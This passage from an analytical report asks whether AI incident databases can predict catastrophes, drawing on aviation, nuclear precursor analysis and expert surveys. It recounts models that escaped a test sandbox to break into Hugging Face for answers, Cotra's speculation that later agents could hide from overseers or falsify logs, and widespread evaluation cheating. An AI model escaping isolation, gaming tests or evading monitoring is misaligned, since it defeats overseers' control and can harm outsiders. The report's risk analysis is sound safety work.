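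Their data stop in October 2025, and cyberattacks seem to have increased sharply since then. In late November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no counts. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. According to the NCSC, they worked faster, more cheaply and more exhaustively, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. Only three weeks earlier, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in software flaws that companies were finding.

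Japan does have counts of unauthorised access to personal data. Businesses reported 830 cases to its privacy regulator between 1 and 16 October 2026, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate over those 16 days was about five times September's. By comparison, the AIID's summer roundup had 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity worldwide.

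The Japanese figures cover all unauthorised access, whether or not the attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools but does not give a share. The figures also leave out financial and telecoms firms. One break-in at a supplier may lead many of its clients to file reports, which matters more if such breaches are increasing, as Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) indicates. Even so, a fivefold jump within weeks is hard to explain by reporting habits alone. Together with the NCSC's warning, the jump is better evidence of growing harm than anything the incident databases have on cyberattacks, though it doesn't show that each attack has become more likely to succeed.

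### Are the biases stable?

Mengesha and colleagues use the databases partly as a lower bound, since the true amount of harm cannot be smaller than the amount on record. This is broadly right, although the AIID accepts allegations, some of which may be false. But the bound is usually too low to be very useful. For example, a dozen entries on chatbots and self-harm are little help in judging the harm from an estimated 4 million conversations. The number of victims in the entries can also be very uncertain. A language model estimated that the 21 entries on deepfake scams covered harm to between 23 and 970,166 people. The bound is most useful for rare and conspicuous harms, such as deaths in robotaxi crashes, because most of them reach the news.

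The detail in the entries is a stronger defence of the databases. Readers can often learn from a set of news stories how a scam worked or which safeguard failed, which they cannot learn from a complaint total. They can also discover that 77 entries describe three cases.

An incident database with stable biases can show trends correctly even if its totals are wrong. If it always catches 2% of a certain harm, its count will double when the harm doubles. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument when they say that stable biases cancel out between two periods. The arithmetic is correct, but there is good evidence that the biases are not stable. Before 2019, deepfake incidents often took years to reach the AIID. Abraham and colleagues found that the median delay since 2021 has been one day. The AIID editor's search for political fakes in Kosovo and the AIM's switch to language models also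 changed what the databases record.

The databases can also influence the news coverage they depend on. Early in 2026, the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Stories like this may prompt readers to submit more cases.

Reporting bias can also make the count too low. Journalists prefer what is new, so they may stop covering a harm as it becomes common. They are less likely to cover the thousandth faked advert for a miracle cream than the first, even if the later one cheats more people.

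A small change in the share of AI harms that a database records can greatly change its yearly total. The AIID's total rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. If contributors had caught 2% of all AI harms in 2024 and 3.1% in 2025, the total would have risen by the same amount with no increase in harm.

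## Do many small incidents foretell a catastrophe, and of what kind?

Even a complete count of small AI harms would help forecast a catastrophe only if the small harms and the catastrophe shared causes. Engineers in older industries have argued for nearly a century about whether minor and major accidents do. Small events preceded some of the worst disasters in those industries, but usually only one or two of those events mattered, and the total number of minor accidents predicted the disasters poorly.

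### The accident triangle

McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation, where the case for studying small events is very strong. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system for reporting near misses.

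This is a good argument for keeping a database to help prevent accidents. Anyone who had read about the United flight would have known how the next crash could happen, but not how many crashes to expect.

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar ones cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle, and many took it to mean that cutting the number of events at the base would cut the number at the top in proportion. If AI harms followed such a ratio, the large number of faked adverts would suggest that a catastrophe involving fraud was close.

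The ratio has not held up well. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can check it because Heinrich's files are missing. He also cited insurance data in which claims for small injuries had fallen much faster than claims for costly ones. If the two had the same causes, they should have fallen at similar rates. Heinrich's own wording was also narrower than the popular version, since he compared "similar" accidents. The ratio could therefore relate bruises to broken hips from falls on the stairs, but not falls on the stairs to refinery explosions.

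On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the rig owner Transocean were aboard the Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job. That evening the well blew out. The explosion killed 11 people, and the oil spill cost BP tens of billions of dollars, far more than the $1 billion that counts as a catastrophe here. The crew had misread a pressure test and then missed signs that oil and gas were entering the well. Habits that prevent minor injuries, such as holding the handrail, don't help anyone read a pressure test.

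The disaster did have a precursor, though. Four months earlier, a very similar failure had occurred on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, and that crew had regained control of the well. A report of that incident would have been more useful to the Deepwater Horizon's crew than seven years of injury statistics, but the US national commission on the spill found that Transocean had not adequately passed on the lessons to them.

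Systems-safety researchers explain this by looking at how an organisation has built and runs a system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) separates losses from the conditions that can lead to them. It treats the "Swiss cheese" model of disasters, in which holes in several layers of defence happen to line up, as outdated. A single budget cut or design choice can weaken several layers together, so the holes seldom line up at random.

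Few companies make the models that underlie AI products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents that McGregor co-wrote, estimates that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers. A model defect that causes trivial harm at one firm could therefore affect thousands of firms on the same day. The small incident and the large one would then have the same cause and differ only in how many firms were affected.

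Trout and colleagues also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. They contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025. This is weaker evidence, because the examples involve different products and failures. A longer record also tends to contain more extreme cases even when the underlying danger stays the same.

### Precursor analysis

Nuclear regulators rate each near miss by how close it came to disaster. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the fault after about 20 minutes. In March 1979 a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators made the same mistake. But their reactor had been near full power, and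 about half of its core melted.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a programme of precursor analysis that year. An analyst takes a real event, notes which safeguards failed, and estimates the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too. Suppose two safeguards remained, one that fails 1 time in 10 and another that fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if its chance of leading to core damage was at least one in a million.

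Adding up these chances gives a rough estimate of how many disasters to expect from such events over the period studied:

expected disasters ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Each p is the chance that one precursor would have become a disaster. The number of events may matter little. Suppose a database holds 200 trivial events, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of having become a catastrophe, and three serious ones, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The trivial events contribute 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02 expected catastrophes and the serious ones 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, or 88% of the total. One more serious event would add as much as 500 more trivial ones, but it would barely change a chart of yearly incidents.

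*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on adapting nuclear and aviation incident reporting to AI. The main obstacle to precursor analysis is that the databases seldom record which safeguards remained. A typical entry names the system and describes the harm, but does not record whether a person had to approve the action, whether a monitor raised an alarm, or how much worse the outcome could have been. News reports rarely contain this information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although such tracking is routine in other high-risk industries.

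Sidhu and colleagues cite one of the few figures on safeguards. In an analysis of faults in generative-AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, which suggests that automated monitoring is not very reliable even for ordinary faults. A nuclear analyst can estimate failure rates from thousands of similar pumps and valves, but AI companies replace their models every few months. AI safeguards also may not be independent. If a company uses one model to monitor another built in the same way, both may fail in the same situation.

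The sum also leaves out any kind of disaster that has had no precursor yet. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (*Dark Speculation*, 2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Incident databases cover only the first group and some near misses. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta.

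### The Hugging Face incident

The best test so far of whether an AI incident can foretell something worse took place in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the evaluation. Nobody had told them to do this. They accessed a limited amount of internal data and some credentials. Hugging Face revoked the credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

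*Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says the available evidence suggests that OpenAI learned of the escape only about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the attack.

This was a serious event by the standards of precursor analysis. OpenAI's isolation failed, its monitoring apparently failed too, and Hugging Face's defences did not keep the agents out. The damage stayed small partly because Hugging Face detected the attack and partly because the agents were only looking for test answers, which nobody had designed as a safeguard. There is no sound way to estimate the chance that the incident would have caused $1 billion in damage. But if it was even 1 in 100, the incident would count for as much as 100 of the trivial events in the invented example.

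Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, was one of three people who spent six days investigating the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. She says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that it may be the clearest warning shot of loss of control that anyone ever gets. The agents were capable enough to do something alarming but made little effort to hide it. She expects later agents to pay more attention to whether people are watching. They might secretly take over some of a company's computers, or corrupt the training data of future models, without attacking an outsider who would raise the alarm. Investigators would also struggle if the agents had falsified the logs or no longer reasoned in readable English.

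If Cotra is right, the number of visible incidents could fall as the danger grows. A year with few recorded incidents could then reflect either better safeguards or agents that are better at avoiding detection.

CNAS recommends more research on making AI systems follow human intentions, oversight of models that companies use only internally, mandatory incident reports that cover those models, and more money for the US government's AI testing centre. That centre has about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart has about $88 million. The argument for mandatory reporting seems especially strong because, as Redwood's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt pointed out, companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than ones they can contain. An OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company.

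Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of more powerful AI, doubt that people will make good use of warning shots. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that models had already cheated, deceived and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that most people had reacted with indifference. They expect each slightly worse case to seem like old news. They also argue that a clear disaster would probably come from a fairly weak AI and lead people to the wrong remedy. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

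Their deeper objection is that AI developers can't trace a model's behaviour to its cause, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, by contrast, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and materials because they understood the spacecraft. If this objection is right, the comparison with aviation fails at a crucial step, because an incident report prevents a repeat only if somebody can find the cause and fix it.

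The July incident led to an outside investigation and inquiries from the EU, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law. Some of the causes were ordinary, such as a failure to isolate a computer network, which engineers can fix without understanding why a model tried to escape. Understanding the model matters more if future agents can defeat any isolation that engineers build.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, acknowledged the objection that he and others had described the agents in overly human terms. OpenAI had set up a hacking test, the agents hacked something to pass it, and the damage was modest, so one need not suppose they wanted freedom or power. This seems a fair reply to the more dramatic accounts. But an agent cheating on a test can damage a power station as much as one that means harm, so the objection matters less for precursor analysis, which examines what failed and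 what would have happened if the remaining safeguards had failed too.

### Expert surveys and capability tests

Expert surveys can cover catastrophes that have had no precursor. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and may then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, experts in that field divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Those thresholds are 20,000 and 100 times the ones used in this report.

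The experts estimated a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome from weapons and cyberattacks, which the study treats as a single risk, if governments and companies carry on as they are. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate was 12%. For fraud and scams, it was between 5% and 10% with precautions, and presumably higher without them. The experts' ranking therefore differs from the databases, where fraud has the most entries. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts also thought that scams could reshape business and society even without a catastrophe.

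The percentages are hard to believe. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, though Saeri and colleagues caution against adding these chances up because they overlap. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some had volunteered, and they rated only risks in their own fields. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. The definition of catastrophe was also broad enough to include harms such as a global collapse of democracy, and some experts may have been thinking of losses that build up over years rather than one event.

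The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, but it groups some of the most important candidates together. The category "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers computer viruses, autonomous weapons and engineered diseases, which have very different precursors. The last round of the survey also took place eight months before the Hugging Face incident.

Testing models can give earlier warning of a specific danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to Trout and colleagues, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Tests can also reveal cheating. CNAS reports that in evaluations that Britain's AI Security Institute published in July, every leading model cheated or tried to. METR found that cheating accounted for at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks.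 The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also cheating on a test, so such tests can reveal a cause of incidents even when nothing has gone wrong outside the laboratory.

A hacking test may be easier than a real attack, for example if nobody is defending the target. It also can't show how many people will try such an attack. But it can show that a model can carry one out before anyone has used the model to cause harm. An incident database can show this only after an attacker has succeeded and somebody has reported it.

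However, tests like this soon go out of date. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams planned biological attacks with and without a language model. The model made little difference. That result was reassuring about the models of the time, but it provides almost no evidence about those of late 2026.

### Six possible catastrophes

Small incidents are more informative about a catastrophe that would need only more copies of the same failure than about one that would need a different target, a more capable system or a failure that nobody has seen. The table compares six possible catastrophes on this basis and on whether a public database would record the small incidents before the large one.

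| Possible catastrophe | Would small cases share causes with a large one? | Would a database record them first? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Partly. Many small scams can add up to billions, especially if they rely on the same advertising system. A single huge loss would more likely come from an attack on a bank or payment network. | Yes. Databases already hold many cases, though police complaint figures capture far more of the losses. |
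| Vehicles | Seldom for ordinary crashes, which usually involve one car. More often for fleet-wide stoppages, because one bad update or network failure could affect thousands of cars. | Very probably. Crashes and stranded cars are public, and US regulators require reports of many crashes. |
| Cyberattacks | Often. The same tools and software flaws can serve for a small theft or an attack on a power grid. The target and the speed at which the attack spreads make much of the difference. | Only in part. Many victims keep quiet, so security agencies and capability tests are likely to give earlier warning. |
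| Loss of control | Partly. Weak isolation and poor monitoring could contribute to both. A more capable agent might also hide, which would make earlier cases a poor guide. | Only if the agents affect outsiders or a company discloses the incident. The Hugging Face case met both conditions. |
| Military use | Partly. A targeting error could recur across many strikes that use the same software. Escalation between nuclear powers would also depend on political decisions that small cases do not reveal. | Unreliably. Deaths may make the news while AI's role stays secret, as with the school strike in Iran. |
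| Biological weapons | Partly. Failed attempts could show where AI helps and which safeguards work, but there may be very few of them. One success could be enough for a catastrophe. | Probably not. Plotters and governments both have reasons for secrecy, so the first public case could be the catastrophe itself. |
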